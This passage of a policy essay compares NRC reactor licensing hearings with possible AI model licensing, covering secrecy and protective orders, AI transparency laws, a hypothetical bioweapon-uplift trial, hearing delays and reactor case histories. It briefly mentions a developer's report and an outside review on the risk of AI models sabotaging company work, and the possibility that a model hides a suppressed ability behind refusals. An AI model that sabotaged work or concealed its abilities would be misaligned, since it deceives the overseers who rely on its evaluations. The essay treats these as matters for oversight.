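The Mothers for Peace's best reply was that the NRC had already held closed hearings on security. In 2004 and 2005 the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League contested Duke Energy's plan to test fuel containing weapons plutonium at its Catawba plant. After disputes over which documents he needed to see, the League's expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, saw protected security information, and a board heard evidence on the fuel's security in closed session. If vetted opponents could see how plutonium was guarded,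 the Mothers for Peace could reasonably ask why they could not see the assumptions behind an estimate of radiation doses.

Without access, the group also had little chance of meeting the rules on contentions. It could describe a possible attack but could not show where the staff's analysis had gone wrong. No opponent tested the Commission's conclusion, though it may have been right, since the casks are heavily built and have no moving parts. The same commissioners decided what to keep secret and how to rule on the case.

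The Mothers for Peace at least got a study of terrorist attacks. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the NRC's refusal to consider terrorism in its environmental review of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, so whether the NRC must study such attacks depends on where the plant is.

### Sorting a developer's safety case

An AI developer's safety case would also contain commercial secrets and dangerous details, but more of it would be sensitive. A reactor's main safety features, such as emergency pumps and containment, have been public for decades. An AI company may regard its whole method of making a model safe as a trade secret, and a description of the method's weaknesses would help people get around it.

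A developer could still make much of its safety case public. It can publish its claims about what the model will not do, the level of risk it treats as unacceptable, and summaries of its tests, including how many people took part and how many succeeded. It can also publish the limits of those tests, the names of outside evaluators, and its record of past incidents. None of this would help an attacker much, and competitors already know most of it in outline.

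Trusted reviewers under a protective order could see the full test results, the records of conversations with the model, and reports of unrepaired weaknesses. They could also see the test questions, which have to stay out of public view because a developer could train a later model on them. Many of the weakness reports become harmless once the company repairs the fault, so they need protection for a shorter time than a reactor's layout does.

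No outside party should hold the model's weights, the detailed training methods, or instructions for making a weapon. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. A reviewer can often work without holding these things, by using the model on the developer's computers or by reading a dangerous document in a secure room and leaving it there.

The main difficulty with this division is that the training methods are sometimes the evidence. If a developer claims that its training removed a dangerous ability, a reviewer needs to know how the training worked to judge whether the ability is gone or the model has only learned to refuse. The regulator's own experts would have to examine the methods and give the parties as full a summary as they could.

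Congress would also have to protect information about how to defeat an AI model's safeguards, because the law on safeguards information covers nuclear facilities and materials and has no equivalent for AI. A board's protective order would bind the people who signed it, but a developer would want heavier penalties for disclosure before letting an opponent's expert see its model's unrepaired weaknesses.

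### What outsiders see now

Current AI laws leave most of these choices to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which the public cannot obtain through a records request.

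New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers redact what they publish. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. The European Commission can demand technical documents and evaluate a model, including through independent experts, but its officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

The NRC limits company secrecy more strictly than the California law does. A reactor company must request secrecy and justify it in a sworn statement, and an opponent with an admitted contention can ask a judge for the missing passages. Under the California law, a company makes its own redactions without prior approval. A regulator could later challenge a redaction, but a researcher who suspected a company of hiding an embarrassing result as a trade secret could not ask a judge for the missing passage.

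Some developers go beyond what the law requires. In October 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and published its own opinion, which agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Readers could therefore see that someone outside the company had examined the evidence and was free to criticise it.

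Such a review depends on the company's consent. Evaluators usually work under a contract that sets how long they can test a model and what they can see, and the company can decline to invite them again. METR disclosed in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received confidential information. An intervenor under a protective order would also have to keep secrets, but a judge would settle disputes about what she could see and publish, and the company could not end her access because it disliked her conclusions.

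### A disputed claim about biological weapons

Suppose a regulation bars any model that more than doubles an untrained person's chance of completing the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. A developer runs a trial with harmless tasks that require similar skills. Thirty people get only the internet, and another 30 also get the model. Six people in the first group succeed (20%) and nine in the second (30%). The second group's success rate is 1.5 times the first's, so the developer claims to have met the standard. An opposing group disputes this, but the arguments it can make depend on how much of the evidence it is allowed to see.

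| Access | What the group sees | What it can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The standard, the size of the trial and the number of successes | Whether the trial was large enough to support the claim |
| Protective order | The tasks, the scoring rules and records of the participants' conversations with the model | Whether the trial was fair and the developer counted its results properly |
| Vetted specialist in a secure room | The real weapons work that the tasks imitate, and supervised use of the model without its safeguards | Whether the tasks left out the step at which untrained people usually fail |
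| None | No weights or training methods | Nothing directly, but it can ask for a test |

The public figures alone would support a strong contention. Because the trial was so small that a few people's luck could change the result, the figures are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with the model multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.6 to 3.7. They do not show that the true factor is below 2, and the developer has the burden of proof. A statistician could make this argument without access to secret information, but only if the developer published the counts. If the developer said only that the model met the standard, the group would have nothing specific to dispute. A rule on what developers must publish would therefore matter as much as a rule on access.

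Under a protective order, the intervenors might learn that five people in the second group never opened the model. The developer counted them as failures. Leaving them out gives nine successes among 25 people, or 36%, and a factor of 1.8, which is much closer to the limit. The developer could reply that some real users would not bother with the model either. A board could hear that argument in a closed session and publish its ruling with little redaction, because the argument would not help anyone make a weapon.

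The vetted specialist would deal with the most dangerous part of the dispute. She might know that most beginners fail at one particular step, and that the developer's harmless tasks included nothing like it. Explaining this in public would tell people which step to work on, so the board would have to hear her in private and keep most of its reasoning secret. Her background check would also have to be fast, or the regulator would have to clear some specialists or public advocates in advance. A check for access to safeguards information can take 180 days, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

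The group might also suspect that further training would bring back abilities the developer had suppressed. Testing this requires the weights. The group could write the test and ask the board to have the regulator's laboratory run it and give both sides the result. The developer would object to the time and expense, and the board should probably refuse the request unless the group gave a specific reason for its suspicion. The case for running the test would be much stronger if the developer planned to publish the weights, since anyone could then do the extra training.

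The NRC's new disclosure rule excludes internal communications and drafts, which could cause problems in AI licensing. An employee's message warning that the trial was too small might count as an internal communication, and an early report with a worse result might count as a draft. In a reactor case, the intervenor can often have its own expert repeat the applicant's calculation. Few groups could repeat a trial of this kind, so an AI regulator should be more cautious about letting developers withhold such documents.

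### Deciding on evidence the public cannot see

If a board relied mainly on the specialist's testimony, most people would have to trust the judges without knowing the reasons for the decision. That trust would be reasonable only if people knew something about how the judges had reached it.

It would help to know that someone who wanted the opposite result had seen and questioned the evidence. An opponent's expert was in the room at Catawba, but no opponent saw the evidence and questioned it at Diablo Canyon. It would also help if the judges had no interest in keeping the evidence secret. The AEC had such an interest when it withheld its advisers' doubts about Fermi 1, which would have embarrassed the agency but not helped an attacker. A regulator can reduce the risk of this by having a judge outside the licensing staff rule on each claim of secrecy, and by requiring an unclassified statement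 of all secret evidence, as the NRC does for classified material.

Even with these protections, an intervenor who lost could tell her members only that she had seen the evidence and could not discuss it. Some would suspect that the developer had won her over, and she could not prove otherwise. Groups may therefore refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, giving up access to the evidence so that they can speak freely.

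An AI regulator could eventually publish more of its secret record than the NRC can. A reactor may run for 60 years or more with the same walls and much of the same equipment, so a weakness in its defences can stay dangerous for decades. Many secrets about an AI model become harmless once the company has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model. The regulator could set a date for publishing the withheld part of each decision and postpone it only for material that was still dangerous, such as the specialist's testimony about making a weapon. Judges who know that outsiders will read their full reasons in two years have a motive to write reasons that will stand up to scrutiny. For a model whose weights are already public, though, publication would come too late to change the outcome.

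## How much time hearings add

A long contested hearing does not necessarily delay a reactor's licence or opening, although such hearings have a reputation for holding up reactors. Orrick calls the process lengthy, and Newsroom America reports that past hearings "often took years", but these statements describe how long hearings last, not how much later a licence came or a plant opened.

### When a hearing causes delay

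A hearing delays a licence only if it ends after everything else the licence needs, mainly the staff review. A late licence delays a plant only if the company is otherwise ready to start building or to load fuel. In scheduling terms, a hearing delays the plant only if it is on the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish.

Suppose the staff need 18 months to review an application, and a contested hearing starts during the review and ends in month 13. The hearing adds no delay, because the NRC can still issue the licence in month 18. A shorter hearing, lasting 10 months, would delay the licence by 10 months, to month 28, if it could not start until the review ended.

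Whether the 10 months matter depends on the company. If a company cannot raise the money to build until month 30, it will start construction in month 30 either way.

| Hearing | Month of licence | Start of construction if money is ready in month 18 | Start of construction if money is ready in month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| 13 months, alongside the review | 18 | 18 | 30 |
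| 10 months, after the review | 28 | 28 | 30 |

The test can miss indirect effects. The engineers who review an application may also have to write testimony, so a hearing held alongside the review could slow the review down. A bank might also refuse to lend until the board has ruled, in which case the hearing would be one reason the money came late. These effects are plausible but hard to measure because nobody records, for example, when the bank would otherwise have lent.

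### Why hearings used to come last

According to the NRC's March 2026 proposal, boards took about three and a half months on average to rule on a proposed contention under the old rules. The evidentiary hearing then usually waited for the staff review. After that, the NRC's non-binding milestones for informal hearings allowed about nine months for a decision, but this stage took substantially longer on average.

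The NRC's staff said the proposed rule would cut at least six weeks from the stage at which boards admit contentions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*. They said it would also save a year or more by removing the wait before the evidentiary hearing, and cut the evidentiary stage from nine months to four or five.

These figures add up to a cut of well over a year in hearing time, but licences would not come that much sooner. Before the evidentiary hearing, the board was waiting for the staff review, which had to be finished before a licence could be issued anyway, so removing that wait saves no time by itself. Time is saved because the evidentiary stage, which used to add nine months or more after the review, now overlaps with it. Most challenged cases will not benefit, because they never reach that stage.

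Even a hearing that finishes after the rest of the licensing review may not interrupt a plant's operation. If the owner of an operating reactor applies for a renewed licence at least five years before the old one expires, the reactor can keep running until the NRC decides. Entergy applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of its two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper contested the application, and the case was still going when the old licences expired in 2013 and 2015, but the reactors kept running. The case was part of the pressure on Entergy to close the plant, and it ended only after the company agreed in January 2017 to do so. The NRC renewed the licences in 2018.

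### Delay in the 1970s and 1980s

Complaints about licensing delay grew in the 1970s, when a new plant could take ten years or more to plan and build. In March 1979 the Congressional Budget Office, which had no stake in the industry, published *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*. The report treated licensing as one of several causes of delay. Construction problems and changing safety requirements also slowed plants down, and many utilities postponed theirs when growth in electricity demand slowed.

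After the Three Mile Island accident that same month, the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then became a real possibility that finished reactors would stand idle waiting for licences, and in 1981 the agency sent Congress regular forecasts of how long they might wait. The forecasts relied on construction completion dates that were often too optimistic. If a utility expected to finish a reactor in June but finished it the following March, nine months of predicted licensing delay disappeared.

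The Seabrook plant, on the coast of New Hampshire, is the clearest example of a finished reactor that had to wait to operate. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, its main owner, completed the first reactor in July 1986. The NRC required an evacuation plan for everyone within about 10 miles, and part of that area was in Massachusetts. In September, five months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis announced that Massachusetts would not submit a plan because he did not believe people could get away safely, especially from the crowded summer beaches.

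In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's own plan if a state refused to take part. The owner wrote one for the Massachusetts towns, and the state and several citizens' groups contested it before a licensing board. The owner filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, while the reactor was still idle. The board approved the plan in November 1989, the NRC issued a full-power licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that August.

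The Seabrook reactor waited about three years and eight months for its licence. The delay was very expensive, but the hearing caused only part of it. Even if nobody had requested a hearing, Seabrook would have lacked an acceptable plan for Massachusetts until the NRC changed its rules. The board's decision came two years after that change, and federal officials were still reviewing the plan for some of that time. The Shoreham plant on Long Island had a similar dispute over evacuation.

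Seabrook was already late before the evacuation dispute began. The company had planned to start the first reactor in 1979. Work stopped for several months in 1977, and briefly in 1978, while regulators reconsidered the cooling system, which opponents had challenged. Work stopped again in 1984 because the owners ran short of money. Intervenors were partly responsible for the stoppages over the cooling system, but not for the company's weak finances.

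### The recent combined licences

The eight sites that received combined licences for large reactors between 2012 and 2018 provide better evidence, because their records show what still had to be done before each licence could be issued.

Vogtle's licence took about three and a half years, instead of the estimated two to two and a half, according to Finan's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Finan attributes the difference largely to delays in certifying the AP1000 design, including new requirements after Fukushima. The dates support this. The board had ended the contested case by May 2010, but the NRC did not certify the revised design until December 2011, two months before it authorised the licence, so the contested case did not delay the licence. The mandatory hearing came later. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory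 Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes such hearings as held at the end of licensing, and Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory estimate that they typically added about six months.

The licence for two more AP1000s at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina took about four years, and Finan again mainly blames the design certification. Several other combined licences took six to nine years, which Finan attributes to applicants who cut their spending as the market changed.

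The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants shorter hearings, so it had a reason to blame them for the slowest cases. Finan mostly blames other things, which makes the explanation more credible. The same report also warns that contested hearings sometimes take "a year or more", but it gives no source and does not compare the hearings with the staff reviews. Some hearings may well last that long, but we can infer little from their length alone about how much they delay licensing.

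At Turkey Point, the hearing probably delayed the licence but not construction. The staff finished their review in late 2016, but the board did not rule on the underground wastewater until July 2017. The NRC issued the licence the following April, after the mandatory hearing. Florida Power & Light had already decided in 2016 to put off construction, and it has not built the reactors.

No company has built a reactor at six of the eight sites, including all four that had an evidentiary hearing. The long wait for a licence may have made those projects less attractive, because natural gas became much cheaper in the meantime, but a faster hearing would have saved only part of that wait. Most of it was for the staff review, the reactor design or the applicant.

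Construction at the two remaining sites took far longer than planned. Vogtle's owners expected to start the new reactors in 2016 and 2017 but started them in 2023 and 2024. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in March 2017. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned their two reactors that July after spending about $9 billion.

### Slow reviews and incomplete applications

A company can also lose time by applying too early. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application it had received almost two years earlier from Oklo, a California start-up that wanted to build a very small reactor in Idaho. The agency said Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the classification of its safety systems.

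The NRC's own procedures can take longer than they need to. Finan reports that reviews by the agency's lawyers, managers and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have at times taken about a third of the schedule for a safety evaluation. The NRC first scheduled 27 months for a reactor that TerraPower planned in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and later cut this to 19. Much of the saving came from running those reviews at the same time as each other and the final editing of the safety evaluation, which reduced the last stage from nine months to four. The agency shortened the schedule under pressure from an executive order, without changing the contested hearing.

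The NRC has promised that hearings will finish no later than the staff's review, which becomes harder as reviews get faster, especially if a serious new contention comes up late. For a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, the NRC planned a review of just under 17 months. A hearing that ended after 13.5 months would finish only about three months before that review, but well before Vogtle's longer one.

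### The NRC's savings estimate

In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC estimated that the new rules would save $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030. This is the value of the working hours people would no longer spend on hearings, and does not include any benefit from plants opening sooner.

The agency assumed that opponents would request a hearing in 15 cases a year. It estimated the hours each participant would spend on an average case under the old and proposed rules, and multiplied those hours by an hourly rate.

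| Participant | Hours per case, old rules | Hours per case, proposed rules | Hourly rate | Saving over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $459 | $21.5 million |
| Judges, their staff and the Commission's appeals lawyers | 4,700 | 3,450 | $158 | $14.8 million |
| NRC staff taking part in the case | 4,150 | 3,050 | $158 | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $296, rising to $328 | $2.7 million |

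For applicants, saving 625 hours per case at $459 an hour comes to $21.5 million over 75 cases. The four savings total $52 million, from which the NRC subtracted about $0.3 million for writing the final rule. Discounting at 7% a year, because money saved later is worth less, reduces the total to $39.6 million.

Most of the hours are educated guesses. The NRC had limited internal data on its own staff's time and none on applicants' time, so it assumed that applicants spend slightly less time than the staff do. It also had no data on petitioners and assumed that they spend half as much time as applicants. It lacked useful data on the judges and appeals lawyers, and said that estimate was subject to "substantial uncertainty". Only the $13 million for the NRC's staff draws on the agency's own records, and it still depends on a forecast of the hours saved.

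The number of cases is just as uncertain. The NRC estimated 15 a year partly because it expected up to nine new reactor applications annually, based on the number of companies that had approached it. If companies file half as many applications and opponents challenge half as many cases, the saving will also halve.

The $51.7 million figure is for the proposed rule, not the one the NRC adopted. The petitioners' hourly rate rises in the table because the proposal required them to hire lawyers, a requirement the NRC dropped. At the old rate of $296 and the same hours, petitioners would save about $6.7 million instead of $2.7 million. The NRC also dropped the early arguments on the merits, which it had expected to add work at the start and save work later, so dropping them could increase or decrease the total work. Gayed's account of the final rule gives the same expected caseload, but the hours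 needed a new estimate.

The figure is also small compared with the sums that hearings could affect. It comes to about $690,000 per challenged case, divided among everyone involved. If a company has spent $10 billion on a finished reactor and pays 7% interest, each month of waiting costs it about $58 million, more than the NRC expected everyone to save in five years. The estimate therefore leaves out nearly all of the benefit of faster hearings if hearings keep finished reactors idle. Recent licences suggest that they rarely do, in which case the benefit is mostly savings in lawyers' and engineers' time. A company waiting for permission to start building has usually spent much less, so a month's delay costs it far less.

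When it estimated the rule's net saving, the NRC also left out the harm from faults that a board might miss because the parties had less time. Nobody knows how to put a reliable dollar figure on that harm, but leaving it out makes the net saving look more certain than it is.

### Hearing time and AI releases

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into an index of models' capabilities. It found that from February 2024 to June 2026, the median time in the lead on this index was about seven weeks. The National Law Review puts standard and focused NRC cases at 11 to 13.5 months, which would span some seven or eight changes of leader. The expedited track, at 147 to 162 days, would span about three. Even the 60 days that petitioners have to request a hearing in the most complex reactor cases would be longer than the median time in the lead.

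Epoch's seven-week figure would overstate how often any one company replaces its best model, because several companies take turns in the lead. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one. A model that has lost the lead can stay in use for a long time, and its faults can still hurt people. A ruling after a year would therefore have some value, but it would come after the period when the model was most valuable to its developer.

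AI licensing differs more from reactor licensing on the critical-path test. A reactor company usually faces a long staff review and then years of construction, so a hearing can overlap with other work. An AI developer may have finished training a model before it applies for permission to release it. Suppose the regulator needs two months to check the model and a contested hearing takes 12 months from the application. The hearing would delay the release by 10 months, even if it began on the same day as the regulator's review.

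Hearings would delay some developers more than others, which could change their order in the race more than an equal delay would. A developer that nobody opposed could release after two months while its rival waited for a board, so requesting a hearing could become a way to hurt a competitor. Companies outside the regulator's reach would not have to wait at all.

These problems are much smaller if the licence covers the developer rather than each model. A board could spend a year examining how a company tests its models, protects them from theft and decides whether to release them. The company could then release models under that licence for several years, and keep operating during a renewal case, as Indian Point did. Existing companies would need provisional permission when the law took effect, or they would all have to stop until their first hearings ended. However, the board could not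 examine models that did not exist yet. If a later model had a dangerous new ability, an intervenor would need some way to reopen the case and get a quick hearing.

Licensing a training run would let the hearing overlap with other work, such as building the data centre or preparing the data. A board could decide whether the company's security was adequate and which test results should stop the run. It could not decide whether the finished model was safe, because nobody would yet know what the model could do. The licence would resemble a construction permit under Part 50, and someone would still have to decide whether to release the model once training ended. But a company that already had the computers could be ready to train within weeks, so the hearing would have little time to overlap with other work.

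Licensing each model gives the board the best evidence but the least time. Reviewers could save time by examining only what has changed since the last approval. Finan recommends that the expert advisers do this for reactors that repeat an approved design. This works for reactors because most of the plant stays the same. It might work for a minor update to an AI model, but a developer that trains a new model from scratch cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

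A regulator could also let a developer release a model while the hearing continued, as the NRC can during the late hearing on a combined licence. That would be safe only if the developer could still withdraw the model, so developers who wanted to publish their weights would have to wait until the hearing ended.

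## What intervention has changed in reactor safety

Critics of contested hearings argue that they take time and money without making reactors safer. Testing that claim fairly requires knowing what changed in the plant or the rules in each case, and whether the NRC's staff would have made the same change if nobody had intervened. Nobody can be certain what the staff would have done, but the records often contain clues, such as whether the staff had already approved something that a board later changed.

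### Calvert Cliffs and environmental review

In the 1960s, scientists worried that warm water from reactors' cooling systems would harm fish. The AEC refused to regulate the heat. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, the AEC argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave it power only over radiation, and the courts agreed.

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970 and ended that argument. The AEC issued narrow rules to comply with it that December. A licensing board would consider environmental effects other than radiation only if the staff or a party raised them, and nobody could raise them in a case that had opened before March 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's water standards, the AEC would not investigate further. The AEC would not order environmental changes to a plant under construction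 until the company applied for an operating licence.

Baltimore Gas and Electric was then building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. A local group, the Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, and national organisations including the Sierra Club challenged the AEC's rules in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled for them on all of these points in July 1971, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971). In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and settle only the disputes that parties brought to it. Boards had to weigh environmental effects even when nobody raised them.

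The AEC rewrote its rules, and its staff had to study the wider environmental effects of every plant seeking a licence. The staff would not have done this on their own, because the agency had gone to court to defend the narrower rules. The Calvert Cliffs plant itself changed little. It opened in the mid-1970s and still takes its cooling water from the bay and returns it warmer. The groups won by attacking the AEC's rules, which a contention cannot do, so the case shows the power of a court more than that of a board.

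### The emergency core cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, an emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers working for the AEC in Idaho tested such a system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core.

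The test was a poor imitation of a real reactor, but it cast doubt on the calculations companies used to show that their plants were safe. According to the NRC's history, the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim standards for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter without a public debate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only recently taken up nuclear power, called the standards "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. Opponents began raising the issue in licensing cases for individual plants. To keep the issue from delaying every licence, the AEC agreed to hold one national hearing on the standards.

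The hearing ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, list the participants as the AEC's staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The judges were AEC employees. The citizens' groups argued that nobody could yet calculate reliably whether the water would reach the core. Under cross-examination, engineers from the AEC's laboratories admitted doubts about the computer models.

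The AEC issued the final standards in December 1973. They lowered the maximum allowed cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, where it remains today, limited how much of the cladding could oxidise, and prescribed cautious assumptions for the calculations. Some critics wanted plants shut down, but the AEC did not close any. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, asked it to close twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

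The AEC would have known about the problem without any opponents, because its own researchers found it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was also reviewing the standards during the hearing, so the AEC would probably have tightened them somewhat anyway. But the citizens' groups forced the agency to defend its calculations in public after it had tried to avoid doing so. According to the NRC's own history, the AEC "acted hastily" to protect public confidence and avoid delays.

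It is less clear whether the stricter limits were necessary. Tests in a larger experimental reactor in Idaho from 1978 showed that a core would stay cooler than the required calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations. But nobody knew that in 1973, when the utilities were building reactors much larger than any they had run.

### Byron and Comanche Peak

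In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for Commonwealth Edison's Byron plant in Illinois, the first refusal in the history of commercial nuclear power. The Rockford League of Women Voters and local environmental groups lost on seven of the eight issues they contested at the hearings, but won on their argument that the company could not show that its contractors had built the plant properly. The board found that the company had not ensured that the contractors' inspectors were properly trained and qualified. It was most concerned about the firms that installed the wiring and pipes.

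*Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (Fitzgerald, 1985) is an NRC lawyer's memo to the commissioners, with the decision that ended the case attached. The decision shows that the NRC's staff found the problem first, in early 1982, when an inspection team discovered faults in how the contractors certified their inspectors, though it saw no serious construction defects. The company then had qualified inspectors recheck the first 90 days of work by a sample of the original inspectors. An original inspector passed if the new ones agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as measurements, and 90% of his judgements on the appearance of welds. If he failed, they checked his next 90 days. If he failed again, they checked all his other work that they could still reach, and enlarged the sample.

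The board refused the licence before the final results were ready. The NRC's appeal panel held that the board had been right to withhold the licence but should have waited for the results, and sent the case back. All the inspectors from the two firms passed on objective matters, and one from each firm failed on welds. Engineers examined the discrepancies and concluded that none affected the safety of the design. The company repaired the work that violated the engineering code for pressure equipment. The board authorised the licence in October 1984, and the panel upheld that decision in December.

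The intervenors therefore neither discovered the fault nor brought about the check, which found nothing dangerous. But they made the company prove its case before the plant ran. This was useful because, until the results came in, the staff could not have known whether the inspectors had missed a serious defect.

At Comanche Peak in Texas, intervenors changed much more. The Citizens Association for Sound Energy called two engineers who had worked on the plant's pipe supports, Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle, and they testified that many of the supports were badly designed. If a support fails in an earthquake, it can break the pipe that carries cooling water. An NRC staff team had reviewed their claims and found little wrong. In December 1983 the board ruled that the owner had not shown that it corrected design errors promptly. The owner brought in outside engineers, re-examined the plant and modified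 large numbers of supports before the group settled in 1988. This is some of the best evidence that a hearing can catch something the regulator would have let through. The testimony came from former insiders, though, and the group's part was to get them heard.

### Shoreham

A reactor needs backup diesel generators to run its safety equipment if the grid fails. In August 1983 a crankshaft snapped during a test of one of the three generators at the Long Island Lighting Company's Shoreham plant, and engineers found cracks in the crankshafts of the other two. Suffolk County, an intervenor, argued that the generators were too weak. The company fitted larger crankshafts, and other utilities that had bought generators from the same manufacturer, Transamerica Delaval, jointly inspected theirs. In 1985 a board accepted the rebuilt generators, with limits on their load. The staff would have learned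 of the fault without the county, because a required test had exposed it. The county's case mainly brought closer scrutiny of the repair.

The other dispute at Shoreham concerned evacuation. In February 1983 the county decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in planning one, and New York State supported the county. The company proposed to run an evacuation with its own employees, but a board ruled in 1985 that the company had no legal power to do things like direct traffic. The company held a drill in February 1986, and federal emergency officials who watched it recorded deficiencies. Because of the 1984 ruling in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the county and state could contest the results, and in 1988 a board found fundamental flaws in the plan.

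The company still got its licence. In 1988 a board dismissed the county and the state from the case for obstructing the exchange of evidence, and the NRC issued a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which had never run above 5% of full power. Closing it did make Shoreham's neighbours safer from a reactor accident. But the plant closed because the county and the state refused to cooperate with it, and they could have refused without joining the case.

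### San Onofre

In January 2012 a tube in a nearly new steam generator at the San Onofre plant in southern California began leaking radioactive steam. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, shut the reactor down, and the other reactor was already closed for maintenance. Inspectors found thousands of worn tubes across both reactors, some of them in danger of bursting. The NRC's staff told the company not to restart either reactor without the agency's permission, and in October the company proposed running one of them at 70% power for five months.

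Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC staff were in effect deciding whether to change San Onofre's licence, which would give the public a right to a hearing. In May 2013 a licensing board agreed. Less than a month later, the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently, and said that further proceedings and appeals could take more than a year. The Commission never ruled on whether the board was right, and it said in the case that unreviewed board decisions "do not create binding legal precedent".

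A leak and the inspections that followed, not the intervenor, revealed the danger. The ruling affected what the company did next by making a restart slower and less certain. The worn tubes, the cost of new generators and the income lost while the plant was shut down might have led the company to close it within a year or two anyway. No board heard evidence on whether running at 70% power would have been safe, so the case cannot show whether the closure prevented an accident or shut a reactor that could have run safely.

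### Seabrook's concrete

The clearest recent example of a safety change comes from Seabrook. In 2009 NextEra, which then owned most of the plant, found cracks in the plant's concrete. In 2010 it confirmed the cause, a chemical reaction between the cement and the stone mixed into it, which produces a gel that swells as it absorbs water. The NRC warned other plants in 2011. In 2016 NextEra asked the NRC to approve its method for judging whether the affected buildings were still strong enough. The method relied on tests of large concrete blocks at a laboratory in Texas.

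C-10, a local group with more than 700 members, requested a hearing in April 2017. It argued that the blocks did not represent the concrete at Seabrook, so the company's expansion limits and inspection schedule were inadequate. Its main witness was Victor Saouma, an engineering professor who studies this kind of damage. The staff approved the method with two conditions in March 2019, and the board heard evidence that September.

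The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2020) found that several parts of the method, if left unaltered, would not give reasonable assurance of safety. The board added four conditions:

- NextEra must check a set of control instruments that measure expansion inside the concrete every six months, instead of in 2025 and then every ten years.
- If its calculations show that the steel bars in the concrete will be stressed beyond the point at which they permanently stretch, it must set up monitoring that can prevent or detect their failure.
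- If any area expands much faster than 0.2 millimetres per metre in a year, it must consider whether to inspect the worst areas more often than every six months.
- It must examine every core of concrete that it drills out under a microscope, to look for internal cracks.

The board ruled for NextEra, subject to these conditions. It refused to consider some of C-10's other concerns, including the lack of independent peer review and the risk that salt would corrode the steel, because they fell outside the admitted contention. C-10 asked the board to reconsider and reopen the record. The NRC's staff supported only one part of the request, which was to remove the word "significantly" from the condition on the rate of expansion. That word left the company to judge how much was too much. The board denied the motion in November 2020.

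The staff had known about the reaction for years and had approved the method without any of these four conditions, so they probably would not have imposed them. Whether the conditions were necessary is harder to say. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had judged NextEra's programme adequate in December 2018, before the board's ruling. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Alkali-Silica Reaction Phenomenon* (2025) reaffirmed that view and found ample safety margins, but warned that the concrete might expand beyond the range covered by the laboratory tests. That possible expansion makes frequent, reliable measurement more valuable, though it does not prove C-10 right about the tests.

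### Turkey Point's second renewal

Intervenors have also made the NRC redo an environmental analysis. In 2018 Florida Power & Light applied to renew the licences of the two older reactors at Turkey Point a second time, so that they could run until they were 80 years old. No company had applied to do this before. The company relied partly on the NRC's general study of the environmental effects of renewal, and groups including Miami Waterkeeper argued that this study covered only a first renewal. A licensing board rejected the argument in 2019, and the Commission upheld the board in 2020, after the NRC had issued the new licences.

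In February 2022 the Commission, whose membership had changed, reversed its earlier decision and told the staff to redo the analysis for Turkey Point and other plants seeking a second renewal, including Oconee. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club challenged the new draft for Oconee without success in 2025. The staff had defended the old analysis throughout, so they would not have changed it on their own. Their new study for Turkey Point again found no reason to refuse the licences, and the plant did not change.

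### The sceptics' evidence

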